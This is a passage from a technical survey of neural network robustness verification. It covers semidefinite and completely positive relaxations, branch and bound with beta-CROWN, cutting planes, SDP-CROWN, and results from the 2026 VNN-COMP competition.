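The one-layer theorem has the constraint ‖ReLU(Wx) − ẑ‖ ≤ ρ. One sufficient condition is again trivial: the clean input already meets the target. The other is

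ρ < ẑ_min / (2(1 + κ)) and ‖Wx̂ − ẑ‖∞ < ẑ_min² / (2ρκ),

where ẑ_min is the smallest entry of the target and κ = ‖W‖²‖(WWᵀ)⁻¹‖∞. The inverse exists only if the rows of W are linearly independent, so the layer can't have more neurons than inputs. The target must also be positive in every entry.

The weights of the two-neuron example satisfy these assumptions with κ = 1. For a clean input of 0 and the target (1, 1), the relaxation is tight for every ρ below ¼, whereas the SDP for the worst loss over a box was not exact for the same two neurons. The least-squares problem is easier because a target entry larger than ρ forces its neuron to be on. Under the second condition this applies to every neuron, so the network is linear on all the allowed inputs and the original problem is convex. The theorem shows that the relaxation is also tight in this case. This isn't automatic, because in the bad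 band for one neuron, the neuron also has to be on and the SDP still gives the wrong distance.

Adding a layer makes tightness much rarer. Zhang considers ReLU(ReLU(x)), which equals ReLU(x). For x̂ = −1, ẑ = 1 and ρ = 0.4, the correct distance is still 1.6, but the SDP's bound falls from 1.6 to about 1.43. With one layer, the hidden vector must lie in a ball around ẑ**e**, and the ball's nearest point to the origin is on the axis. With two layers, the first hidden vector only has to lie in a hyperboloid region, where it can tilt away from the axis without getting much longer. In Zhang's experiments on a convolutional MNIST network, the success rate in finding a rank-one solution reached 100% with only the first layer and was 0% with two or more.

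Other exactness results for semidefinite relaxations also concern a single layer. Chiu and colleagues consider a weighted sum of ReLUs, each acting on its own input coordinate, over an ℓ2 ball centred at zero. They prove that their relaxation gives the best constant term for a linear bound on this sum. *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (2026) shows that a larger semidefinite program is exact for one-layer networks whose undecided neurons share inputs only in pairs, under a further regularity condition.

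### A convex program that is exact and still hard

ReLU networks of any depth have an exact convex formulation. *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* starts by describing each neuron with two nonnegative numbers, its output h and the amount r = h − z by which the ReLU raises its input z. The ReLU is then equivalent to h ≥ 0, r ≥ 0 and hr = 0. The network's inputs can also be split into positive and negative parts, and slack variables turn the limits on those inputs into equations. A run of the network then becomes a nonnegative vector v whose first entry is 1 and which satisfies linear equations of the form aᵀv = 0.

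As in the ReLU SDP, a matrix P takes the place of vvᵀ. Each equation becomes aᵀPa = 0, and the entry of P for each product hr must be zero. The difference lies in the last condition. The SDP requires P to be positive semidefinite, while this formulation requires it to be **completely positive**, meaning that

P = v₁v₁ᵀ + … + v_K v_Kᵀ, where no vₖ has a negative entry.

The condition aᵀPa = 0 means that the squares (aᵀvₖ)² add up to zero, so aᵀvₖ = 0 for every k. The products hₖrₖ are nonnegative and also add up to zero, so each one is zero. Every vₖ with a positive first entry is therefore a real run of the network, up to scaling. The objective is a weighted average of the losses in these runs, so it can't exceed the largest of them, and the relaxation is exact.

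If P is only positive semidefinite, the vectors vₖ may have negative entries, so positive and negative products can cancel. In the two-neuron example, r₁ and r₂ are never negative when the network runs, but the entry for their product is about −0.21ε² at the SDP's optimum, so that matrix can't be completely positive.

The set of completely positive matrices is convex, the objective is linear and the other constraints are linear equations. Yet the program is NP-hard to solve, because it gives the exact answer to an NP-hard problem. Replacing the ReLUs with a convex cone moves the difficulty into the cone, where even testing whether a matrix is completely positive is NP-hard. This is why the Tractability Principle of Ben-Tal and Nemirovski requires an efficient separation routine as well as convexity, and no such routine is known for the completely positive cone.

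Duality doesn't remove the difficulty. The dual cone contains the copositive matrices, which are the symmetric matrices M with uᵀMu ≥ 0 for every vector u without negative entries. By weak duality, any feasible dual point still proves a bound. But testing whether a matrix is copositive is co-NP-complete, as Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026) note in *(DNN)²*, so even checking such a proof can be hard, whereas checking one for a linear program is easy.

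One way to make the program tractable is to require only that P be positive semidefinite and have no negative entries, which gives an SDP. This condition is equivalent to complete positivity for matrices with at most four rows, but weaker for larger ones. *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* tested this relaxation on 100 random networks with two inputs and ten hidden neurons. The relaxation was often exact, while the ReLU SDP never was. Dropping the nonnegativity requirement without adding pre-activation bounds gave relative errors of 243 or more. Zhang, Papalia and colleagues tested the relaxation on small random networks of various widths and depths and found it exact in all but two cases. They leave open whether it remains exact for larger, trained networks.

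## How do verifiers tighten dual bounds in practice?

When the linear programming dual fails to certify a safe network, the error often comes from the triangle relaxation, and better multipliers cannot remove it. A verifier can eliminate a neuron's triangle by treating the neuron's on and off cases separately, or it can add constraints that exclude some of the points the triangles allow. Each new constraint gets its own multiplier, so a backward pass can still compute the bound.

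### Branch and bound

**Branch and bound** splits the problem into cases and bounds the loss in each one. The verifier picks an unstable neuron and makes two copies of the problem, one where the neuron's input z is at least 0 and its output is z, and one where z is at most 0 and its output is 0. Neither copy needs a triangle for this neuron. If the bound for a case is negative, that case is safe. Otherwise the verifier splits it again on another unstable neuron. The network is safe once every case is. If the search stops early, the largest bound among the current cases is still a valid bound on the loss.

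In the two-neuron example, suppose the correct class scores 2.5ε, so that the linear program's bound of 3ε is too loose to certify the network. Splitting the first neuron, whose input is x₁ + x₂, gives two cases:

- if it is on, the score is at most (x₁ + x₂) + ½(x₁ − x₂) + ε, which is at most 3ε;
- if it is off, the score is at most ½(x₁ − x₂) + ε, which is at most 2ε.

The off case needs no further splitting. The overall bound hasn't improved, because in the on case the second neuron's triangle still allows an output of ε at the corner (ε, ε). Splitting the second neuron in the on case gives a score of 2x₁ if it is on and x₁ + x₂ if it is off, and both are at most 2ε. Every case now has a bound of 2ε, the true maximum, so the loss is at most −0.5ε and the network is safe.

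### One multiplier per split

Each case also restricts the inputs. If the first neuron is off, only inputs with x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 matter. CROWN's backward pass has no way to use this restriction, so early verifiers gave each case to a linear programming solver. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, put the restriction into the dual instead. In the on case they add βz to the loss, and in the off case they subtract βz, for some β ≥ 0. The change is never negative within its own case, so it cannot lower the maximum there, and the restriction can then be dropped. This is weak duality again. The backward pass gets two new rules, where p is the weight on the neuron's output and q the weight on its input:

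- split, on: q = p + β;
- split, off: q = −β.

The rest of the bound stays the same, and setting β = 0 recovers the ordinary rules for neurons that are always on or always off.

The two-neuron example needs no positive β, but a modified version does. Suppose a direct connection also adds 2x₂ to the rival's score, and consider the case where the first neuron is off. The backward pass gives the inputs weights (½ − β, 1½ − β). With β = 0 the bound is 3ε, which the relaxation reaches only at (ε, ε), which this case excludes. With β = 1 the weights are (−½, ½) and the bound is 2ε. The network attains this value at (−ε, ε), so the bound is exact.

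Any β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can improve β and the slopes together by gradient steps and stop at any time. Wang and colleagues prove that, for fixed pre-activation bounds, the best bound found this way equals the optimum of the linear program with the split constraints. They also recompute the pre-activation bounds within each case, which can make the final bound tighter than that optimum.

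They prove that the search is complete, meaning that with enough time it settles every instance. Once the verifier has split every unstable neuron, no triangles remain, so the best bound in each case is exact. Some combinations of cases contain no input at all, and the dual must detect these too. Suppose the two-neuron network has a third neuron with input x₁ − ε/2, and consider the case where the first two neurons are off and the third is on. The first two conditions imply x₁ ≤ 0, while the third requires x₁ ≥ ε/2. With multipliers β, β and 2β, the added terms sum to

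−β(x₁ + x₂) − β(x₁ − x₂) + 2β(x₁ − ε/2) = −βε.

When the constraints in a case contradict each other, increasing β lowers the bound without limit, so the verifier can discard the case as soon as the bound is negative. Plain CROWN misses such contradictions, so splitting with it isn't complete.

A complete verifier can still be slow, because n unstable neurons can produce 2ⁿ cases. The hardness results described earlier make it unlikely that any rule for choosing which neuron to split avoids this growth for every network. In practice, the verifier estimates how much splitting each neuron would improve the bound and splits the one with the largest estimate.

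β-CROWN's advantage is that it examines cases quickly. Wang and colleagues compared it with an older linear programming verifier that chose neurons by the same rule, on 100 properties of a CIFAR-10 network with a limit of one hour each. The older verifier examined about 1,000 cases per property, averaged 2,368 seconds and timed out on 36% of the properties. β-CROWN examined about 510,000 cases per property, averaged 226 seconds and timed out on 6%.

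### Cutting planes

Splitting deals with one neuron at a time. A **cutting plane**, or cut, is a linear inequality that excludes part of the relaxation without excluding any real run of the network, and it can involve many neurons at once. Integer programming solvers have long relied on cuts. To use them here, give each unstable neuron an indicator s that is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. The ReLU is then equivalent to

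h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ us, h ≤ z − l(1 − s), with s equal to 0 or 1.

Letting s take any value between 0 and 1 gives exactly the triangle relaxation. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) derives the dual when the relaxation also contains any number of linear inequalities, or cuts, in z, h and s from any layers. Its method, GCP-CROWN, gives each cut a multiplier that changes the weight on every variable in the cut. The backward pass applies these changes as it reaches each layer.

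In the two-neuron example, the inequalities h₁ ≤ ε + x₂ and h₂ ≤ ε − x₂ from the previous section can serve as cuts. Since x₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/2, both are linear in the neurons' inputs and outputs. Giving each cut a multiplier of 1 reduces the weights on h₁ and h₂ to zero, and the terms in z₁ and z₂ cancel. The remaining constants give a bound of ε + ε = 2ε, which is the true maximum, without any splitting.

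Finding useful cuts is the harder task. Zhang and colleagues take them from an off-the-shelf integer programming solver, which runs on CPUs while a GPU does the branch and bound. They switch off the solver's branching so that it only produces cuts. They solved every instance of one standard benchmark, in under five seconds on average. On a harder benchmark, they verified twice as many instances as the best tool in the 2021 competition. But on large networks the solver may not return any cuts before time runs out.

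Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, get their cuts from the search itself. When the verifier proves a case safe, no harmful input can have that combination of on and off neurons, so the other cases can exclude it. In the two-neuron example, again with a score of 2.5ε for the correct class, suppose the verifier first examines the case where both neurons are on. The rival's score there is 2x₁, at most 2ε, so the case is safe. The resulting cut is s₁ + s₂ ≤ 1. Because hᵢ ≤ 2εsᵢ, it implies

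h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2ε(s₁ + s₂) ≤ 2ε,

which settles the other three combinations at once. Unlike ordinary cuts, this one does exclude real runs of the network, but only runs that the verifier has already proved safe.

A cut from a case with many splits excludes very little. BICCOS, a method from Zhou and colleagues, therefore drops some of the splits and checks whether the case can still be proved safe with the remaining ones. If it can, the cut involves fewer neurons and excludes more. BICCOS also searches many shallow trees for cuts before the main search begins. It works on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks that are too large for cuts from an integer programming solver.

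### Joint constraints for a few neurons

Constraints on several neurons can also help before any splitting, but computing them for every group of neurons takes too long. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, compute them for only two or three neurons at a time. They adapt a rule for choosing which neurons to split, since a neuron that is worth splitting is one whose relaxation is loose. For two chosen neurons, a typical constraint has the form

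(h₁ − c₁z₁) + (h₂ − c₂z₂) ≤ t,

where c₁ and c₂ are the slopes of the chords. The method uses a dual bound to find a valid t for each combination of on and off, and keeps the largest.

In the two-neuron example, both slopes are ½, so the left side is h₁ + h₂ − x₁. In the four combinations it equals x₁, x₂, −x₂ and −x₁, none of which exceeds ε. The constraint is therefore h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + ε, which gives an upper bound of 2ε on h₁ + h₂. Adding the two triangle constraints gives only h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 2ε.

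Shmuel and Katz added this step to the start of Marabou, an exact verifier, and tested it on 344 robustness questions about fully connected MNIST networks, with a limit of 235 minutes each. Marabou solved 301 with the new step and 202 without it. When they computed joint constraints for nearly all the neurons, it solved only 94, because the constraints took too long to compute. The gain was largest on a network with eight layers of 100 neurons, where the number solved rose from 33 to 98 out of 100. The step only added time on many easy questions. These networks are small, and Shmuel and Katz compared the new step with Marabou's default rather than with the fastest verifiers.

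### Affine images for Euclidean perturbations

The methods so far start from an interval for each neuron, which suits ℓ∞ perturbations but is loose for an ℓ2 ball. SDP-CROWN tightens this by also enclosing each layer's inputs in an axis-aligned ellipsoid. This works well if training has limited how much each layer can stretch distances. Otherwise the ellipsoid can be far too large. For example, if two neurons have identical weights, their inputs are always equal, so the possible pairs form a diagonal line segment. An axis-aligned ellipsoid must be wide in both directions to contain that segment, so it also contains pairs in which one neuron is on and the other is off.

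Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, keep the segment by describing a layer's inputs as the image of the previous layer's ellipsoid under the weights, z = Wx + b, in addition to the intervals and the axis-parallel ellipsoid. This description is exact for the first layer. They replace the separate triangle for each neuron with one linear function of z that bounds the weighted sum of all the layer's outputs over the resulting smaller set. They optimize the slopes of this function freely, whereas the earlier method took them from α-CROWN.

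The multipliers for the affine image must satisfy a condition on the largest eigenvalue of a large matrix M, which would normally require a semidefinite solver. Chiu and colleagues replace this eigenvalue with the largest row sum Mᵢᵢ + Σⱼ|Mᵢⱼ| (j ≠ i), which is easier to compute. Because M is symmetric, its largest eigenvalue cannot exceed this sum, so the bound stays valid. Rescaling the matrix can reduce the error. In convolutional layers most entries of M are zero, so a graphics processor can compute the sums quickly.

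The table gives the share of images each method certified on five networks trained without a limit on stretching. No method can certify a larger share than the share that survived a gradient attack.

| Network and ℓ2 radius | Survived attack | Affine image | Affine image with splitting | SDP-CROWN | BICCOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard training, 0.15 | 98% | 69% | 86.5% | 42% | 30.5% |
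| MNIST, trained on attacks, 0.25 | 98.5% | 90.5% | 96.5% | 33% | 3.5% |
| CIFAR-10, standard training, 8/255 | 75.5% | 51.5% | 61.5% | 34.5% | 25% |
| CIFAR-10, trained on attacks, 32/255 | 63.5% | 39.5% | 49% | 9% | 13.5% |
| CIFAR-10, second network trained on attacks, 32/255 | 53% | 37.5% | 42% | 14.5% | 13.5% |

Without splitting, the new method certified 17 to 57.5 percentage points more images than the best earlier method on each network. With splitting, the gain was 27 to 63.5 points, and it took 7 to 49 seconds per image on average. On nine networks whose training did limit stretching, the gain over SDP-CROWN without splitting was smaller, at 2 to 11.5 points.

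### Results of the 2026 competition

Each instance in the yearly VNN-COMP competition consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report 8 teams and 16 benchmarks in the regular track. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks with 3,373 instances. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of these instances (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, solved 3,108, and PyRAT solved 2,679.

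| Networks | Size | Allowed change | Time limit | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 parameters | ranges for 5 inputs | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million parameters | from one pixel to the whole image | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet classifiers trained for certification | convolutional, 7 layers | ℓ∞, 1/255 to 8/255 | 6 minutes on average | 38 of 60 |
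| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | up to 76,000 parameters | ℓ∞, 1/255 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| Binarized traffic sign classifiers | up to 1.8 million parameters | ℓ∞, 1 to 15 | 480 seconds | 36 of 45 |

Some checks on the collision avoidance networks originally took days or never finished, but three tools now solve all 186 within the time limit. Four tools also solved all 100 instances of a benchmark that encodes 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables as ReLU networks, the kind of construction used in the hardness proofs.

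Results on the CIFAR-100 benchmark suggest how much the search contributes. Of the 200 instances, α,β-CROWN proved 127 safe and found counterexamples for 33. SuperSimple, which never splits neurons, also found 33 counterexamples but proved no instance safe. The comparison favours α,β-CROWN because its developers proposed the benchmark and left out images that plain CROWN could certify, and because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

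A bug can make a verifier return a wrong answer. α,β-CROWN gave one incorrect answer, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, had 94 results that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. As a longer-term goal, Ladner and colleagues say tools should supply a proof with each "safe" answer. For methods based on duality, the list of cases and their multipliers could serve as that proof, since checking it takes only arithmetic.

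### Networks that remain out of reach

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its instances change only one pixel. α,β-CROWN solved 20 of 21 instances on image generators that have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs. The vision transformers are more than a thousand times smaller than VGG-16, yet α,β-CROWN left over a third of their instances unsolved.

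These transformers have only two or three layers and use a simpler component in place of standard layer normalization. Attention multiplies computed quantities together and applies a softmax, so its relaxations are looser than a ReLU's. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances. That result warrants caution because the benchmark contains almost no counterexamples that could expose a mistake, and ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks.

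No tool proved any of the binarized traffic sign classifiers safe. α,β-CROWN solved 36 instances, all by finding counterexamples. These networks keep only the sign of each activation, so a tiny change in the input can make their outputs jump.

Some inputs are also hard to verify for classifiers trained for certification. That benchmark's creator ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier timed out in 2,994 of the 60,000 runs (5%), but the rate reached 14.3% for a wide CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255.

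The language benchmark in the regular track uses a classifier with one hidden layer of 128 units, and α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 of its instances. A separate language model converts each sentence into the 30 numbers that the classifier takes as input. The proofs cover boxes of these numbers, but not the language model that computes them.

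## Can semidefinite bounds be computed for large networks?

The matrix in the ReLU SDP has one row for the constant 1 and one for every input and hidden neuron, so the number of entries grows with the square of the network's size. Dathathri and colleagues estimate that standard interior-point solvers need about n⁶ time and n⁴ memory for n neurons. Doubling the network multiplies the time by 64 and the memory by 16. Chiu and colleagues give a lower estimate of roughly n³ time, but even storing the matrix is a problem. One of their CIFAR-10 networks has 65,536 inputs and hidden neurons, and its matrix in double precision would fill the entire 32 GB of the graphics processor they used.

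### Strict feasibility in deep networks

Depth also makes the SDP numerically harder to solve. A strictly feasible point of the SDP is a matrix P that satisfies the constraints and has only positive eigenvalues. In *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification*, Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) computed how large the smallest eigenvalue of a feasible P can be. They used MNIST networks with 20 neurons per layer, images shrunk to 5 × 5 pixels and 512-bit arithmetic. This maximum averaged 2 × 10⁻⁵ for two layers and 4 × 10⁻⁹ for eight, and they could not distinguish it from zero for ten or more. The solver finished 98% of the instances with eight layers, 18% with ten and none with sixteen.

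The simplest cause is a neuron that is always off. The limits on its output h are both 0, so the diagonal entry of P for h², H, must be 0, and a matrix with a zero on its diagonal can't have only positive eigenvalues. Verifiers delete neurons they can prove are off, but small diagonal entries cause a similar problem, because the smallest eigenvalue is never larger than the smallest diagonal entry. In a chain of single neurons, each with weight ½, and with an input between −1 and 1, the ReLU equation limits each neuron's diagonal entry to a quarter of the previous one, so after ten layers the entry is below 10⁻⁶.

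The always-off neuron's largest output is 0. In the dual, a multiplier λ on the constraint H ≤ 0 proves that h ≤ 1/(4λ), because h ≤ 1/(4λ) + λh² for every h. This bound approaches 0 as λ grows, but no finite λ makes it 0. The same can happen in the full SDP. Its feasible matrices are bounded, which makes the dual strictly feasible, so by the conic duality theorem the dual's optimal value still equals the SDP's. But the dual may not attain that value, and the multipliers then grow without limit as the bound approaches it. An interior-point solver stops when the primal and dual values agree closely, so in this case it may never stop, or it may report a wrong optimum. Weak duality still holds, so any multipliers that pass an exact check of dual feasibility prove a valid bound.

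Ueda and colleagues tested five remedies on full-size MNIST images. The table gives the share of problems solved with three of these remedies and with two earlier formulations.

| Layers | Standard SDP | SDP split by layer | Rescaled weights | Loosened ReLU equation | No limits on hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98% | 82% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 14% | 2% | 8% | 100% | 100% |
| 12 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 78% | 100% |
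| 16 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 24% | 66% |

Rescaling the weights would fix the problem in the chain of neurons above, but it hardly helped here, so small weights can't be the whole explanation. The two remedies that worked enlarge the feasible set, so their bounds stay valid but may be looser. Loosening the ReLU equation by 0.01 weakened the bound noticeably. Dropping the limits on hidden activations weakened it only slightly, and Ueda and colleagues conclude that these limits do more harm than good. That conclusion conflicts with the 2018 experiments on the ReLU SDP, in which fewer than 10% of images were certified without the limits. Ueda and colleagues could measure how much the bounds weakened only on problems that every method solved, and all their networks had narrow layers, so the result may not hold for wider ones.

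### Bounding an eigenvalue instead

A verifier needs only a valid bound, not the SDP's solution, so it can work entirely in the dual. Dathathri and colleagues rescale every activation to lie between −1 and 1 and attach nonnegative multipliers λ to the SDP's constraints. The loss plus the multiplied constraints is then a quadratic function of the activations. With v = (1, x), where x lists all the activations, it has the form c(λ) + ½vᵀM(λ)v. For any κ ≥ 0, let θ be the largest eigenvalue of M(λ) − diag(κ), or zero if that is negative. Then

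**loss ≤ c(λ) + ½ Σᵢ (κᵢ + θ)**.

The proof is the same as for the gradient SDP. Since every nonnegative λ and κ gives a valid bound, the solver can improve them by subgradient steps and stop at any time.

The program never has to store M, because an iterative eigenvector method needs only products of M with a vector, and each product takes a fixed number of forward and backward passes through the network. Memory therefore grows in proportion to n instead of n⁴. However, such iterations approach the largest eigenvalue from below, and an underestimate of θ would make the bound invalid. The final certificate needs an estimate that is never too low, such as the row sums that the affine-image method uses.

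On a convolutional MNIST network trained on adversarial examples, this method certified 88% of images for ℓ∞ perturbations of 0.1, compared with 1% for a linear relaxation. On a similarly trained CIFAR-10 network, the figures were 40% and 6% for perturbations of 2/255. Ueda and colleagues expect the loss of strict feasibility to harm first-order methods even more than interior-point methods, though they did not test any first-order methods. Slow convergence would loosen this bound but not invalidate it. Chiu and colleagues consider even the fast SDP solvers impractical beyond about 10,000 neurons.

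### Splitting the matrix by layers

Each ReLU constraint involves only two consecutive layers, so most entries of P, the products of activations from distant layers, appear in neither the constraints nor the objective. One can replace P with a chain of smaller matrices, each covering the constant 1 and two neighbouring layers, and require neighbouring matrices to agree on the layer they share. *Sparse Polynomial Optimisation for Neural Network Verification* (2022) explains that in a chordal pattern such as this chain, blocks that agree where they overlap extend to one positive semidefinite matrix exactly when each block is positive semidefinite. The smaller matrices therefore give the same bound as the full matrix. *Chordal Sparsity for SDP-based Neural Network Verification* (2022) proves this equivalence for DeepSDP, a related semidefinite verifier.

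According to the survey *Chordal and factor-width decompositions for scalable semidefinite and polynomial optimization* (2021), exploiting sparsity cut the computing time by two orders of magnitude on an MNIST network with two layers of 64 neurons. The gain depends on the network's shape. In the CIFAR-10 network with 65,536 inputs and hidden neurons, the first two convolutional layers have 40,960 neurons, so the largest block would still have about 41,000 rows. Splitting the matrix into blocks also doesn't restore strict feasibility, as the table above shows.

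A different saving comes from treating all rival classes at once. The standard method solves one SDP for each rival, which means 999 per image on a dataset with 1,000 classes. Boyer, Rambour and colleagues (2026), in *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, add a variable βⱼ for each rival, equal to 1 for the chosen class and 0 for the others, and maximize

Σⱼ βⱼ · (score of class j) − (score of the correct class), with Σⱼ βⱼ = 1.

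The maximum is taken over all rival classes, so a negative upper bound certifies the image against every one of them. Before relaxation, this problem has the same optimum as the worst of the separate problems. After relaxation, its bound may be looser, because any solution of a separate SDP remains feasible with βⱼ = 1 and mixtures of classes are also allowed. Boyer and colleagues therefore add inequalities that limit the products of β with the activations. They also leave out any class whose highest possible score is below another rival's lowest possible score, and remove stable neurons from the matrix. They report a significant speed-up over solving one SDP per class.

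### One extra multiplier for a Euclidean ball

SDP-CROWN avoids the large matrix. It keeps CROWN's backward pass and uses semidefinite duality only to improve the constant that each layer adds to the bound. It targets the ℓ2 ball, where the neurons' inputs can't all be extreme at once. The sum of the neurons' separate linear upper bounds therefore lies above the true function everywhere in the ball, so it can be lowered and still be a valid bound.

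To find out how far, take a layer whose inputs z satisfy ‖z − ẑ‖₂ ≤ ρ. As in the backward pass, p holds the weights on the neurons' outputs and q the weights on their inputs. The aim is a small constant t with

pᵀReLU(z) ≤ qᵀz + t for every z in the ball.

For any λ > 0, the term (λ/2)(ρ² − ‖z − ẑ‖₂²) is nonnegative in the ball. Adding it to pᵀReLU(z) − qᵀz therefore can't lower the maximum, and the restriction to the ball can then go. The remaining problem separates into one maximization per neuron, with one concave quadratic for zᵢ ≥ 0 and another for zᵢ ≤ 0. Solving these gives

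**t = ½ [ λ(ρ² − ‖ẑ‖₂²) + (1/λ) Σᵢ mᵢ² ], where mᵢ = max(pᵢ − qᵢ + λẑᵢ, qᵢ − λẑᵢ, 0)**.

Chiu and colleagues derive the same formula from the dual of an SDP. The only new parameter is a multiplier λ for each layer, and any positive value gives a valid bound. Gradient steps improve λ together with α-CROWN's slopes.

If the ball is centred at zero, the best λ is ‖m‖₂/ρ, which gives t = ρ‖m‖₂. With α-CROWN's slopes, mᵢ equals qᵢ when qᵢ is positive and 0 otherwise, and the separate triangles would add ρ‖m‖₁. The ℓ1 norm of n numbers can be up to √n times their ℓ2 norm, so for 10,000 neurons t can be up to 100 times smaller than the triangles' constant. Chiu and colleagues prove that for a single layer and a ball centred at zero, no smaller t is valid for the same q.

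In the two-neuron example, over an ℓ2 ball of radius ε, the earlier dual bound of 2.41ε is the sum of ε for the perturbation and √2ε for the triangles. The pair (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂) lies in a ball of radius √2ε, and q = (½, ½), so the new constant is √2ε × √½ = ε. Replacing the √2ε for the triangles with this constant lowers the bound to 2ε, the true maximum.

For deeper layers, the verifier computes ρ by multiplying together the largest factors by which the earlier layers can stretch a distance, so the method needs networks that stretch distances little. Chiu and colleagues retrained all their networks to limit this stretching. On the largest network, which has the 65,536 inputs and hidden neurons, SDP-CROWN certified 63.5% of images in 73 seconds each, and 72.5% survived an attack. SDP-CROWN doesn't always certify as many images as a full SDP. On a small MNIST network, it certified 32.5%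 of images in 2.5 seconds each, while a low-rank SDP solver certified 53% in about 18 minutes each. GCP-CROWN, which adds cutting planes and splits neurons, certified 41% on the same network.

### Low-rank factorization

That low-rank solver factors P as YYᵀ, where Y has n rows and only r columns. This factorization, which comes from Burer and Monteiro, reduces the number of variables from about n² to nr and guarantees that P is positive semidefinite. In the vector picture of the ReLU SDP, each row of Y is the vector for one activation, and r is the dimension of these vectors.

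Limiting the rank shrinks the SDP's feasible set but keeps every matrix that represents an actual run of the network, since those matrices have rank one. The global maximum of the factorized problem therefore lies between the true worst loss and the SDP's optimum. *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations* (2022) uses this to obtain bounds at least as tight as the SDP's. But the factorized problem is nonconvex, and a solver may stop at a local maximum below the true worst loss, which is not a valid upper bound. When the rank limit r is 1, the factorized problem is the original one, and a local search is an adversarial attack.

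The missing proof comes from duality, using the multipliers that the solver returns with a local solution. Let S be the sum of the constraint matrices, weighted by these multipliers, minus the objective's matrix. For any feasible P, the dual value exceeds the objective by ⟨S, P⟩ plus nonnegative terms. If S is positive semidefinite, ⟨S, P⟩ can't be negative, so the dual value is a valid bound, and the optimality conditions make it equal to the objective at YYᵀ. If the smallest eigenvalue of S is instead a negative number −θ, the dual value plus θ times an upper limit on the sum of P's diagonal entries is a valid but looser bound. The eigenvalue method uses the same correction.

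In *(DNN)²*, Zhang and colleagues apply a factorization with r = 2 to the doubly non-negative relaxation, which tightens the SDP by also requiring every entry of P to be nonnegative. Many of these extra constraints hold with equality at once, so the multipliers aren't unique. The solver may return multipliers that give S a negative eigenvalue even when the solution is globally optimal. Zhang and colleagues therefore search among all the multipliers that satisfy the optimality conditions for those that make the smallest eigenvalue of S as large as possible. If that eigenvalue is at least zero, the solution is certified as globally optimal.

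Zhang and colleagues tested networks with random weights and two inputs. On 100 networks with ten hidden neurons, the factorized bound matched the exact answer in 95 cases, and the certificate search never certified a solution that wasn't globally optimal. Across other widths and depths, the solver reached the relaxation's global optimum in 84% to 100% of cases. In a separate timing test on toy networks with k layers of k neurons, the interior-point solver ran out of memory at k = 11, while the factorized solver's time grew much more slowly. These timings exclude the certificate search, which is itself an SDP as large as the original. The method won't be a scalable verifier until there is a faster search, which they leave to future work.

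### Small cones in place of the matrix

If a matrix is positive semidefinite, so is every 2 × 2 block formed from two of its rows and the same two columns. Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, keep only a selection of these small conditions. For activations a and b, let A, B and w stand for a², b² and ab. The condition on their block is w² ≤ AB with A, B ≥ 0, which is the second-order cone constraint

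‖(2w, A − B)‖₂ ≤ A + B.

They combine these constraints with the triangle relaxation, linear limits on each selected product, and the ReLU equation h² = hz. An interval bounds the sum of any products in the equation that they did not select. Any real run of the network, with its exact products, satisfies all these constraints, so the optimum is a valid upper bound. When all three relaxations use the same limits and linear constraints, this bound lies between the SDP's and the linear program's.

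In the two-neuron example, let H₁ and H₂ stand for h₁² and h₂². The ReLU equation is H₁ = x₁h₁ + x₂h₁. The product limits are x₁h₁ ≤ εh₁ and, because (x₂ + ε)(2ε − h₁) is never negative, x₂h₁ ≤ 2ε² + 2εx₂ − εh₁. Adding them gives H₁ ≤ 2ε² + 2εx₂, and the same steps give H₂ ≤ 2ε² − 2εx₂. The cones require h₁² ≤ H₁ and h₂² ≤ H₂, so h₁² + h₂² ≤ 4ε² and

h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2√2ε, or about 2.83ε.

The relaxation attains this value, which lies between the linear program's 3ε and the ReLU SDP's 2.41ε.

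For real networks, Maleki and colleagues select at most 32 products per hidden layer, favouring neurons with wide intervals and a large influence on the loss. On an MNIST network with 500 hidden neurons, trained with the gradient SDP, the cones certified 52% of images for ℓ∞ perturbations of 0.1, compared with 12% for their linear relaxation and 86% for the full SDP. The 12% may understate what linear programs can do, since Dathathri and colleagues reached 39.5% on a network of the same design by using better limits on the activations.

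Maleki and colleagues also run the methods in sequence, trying the linear relaxation first for each rival class, then the cones, and the SDP only if both fail. The sequence certified the same 86% of images as the SDP alone, and its fastest version reduced the average time per image from 329 minutes to 45.

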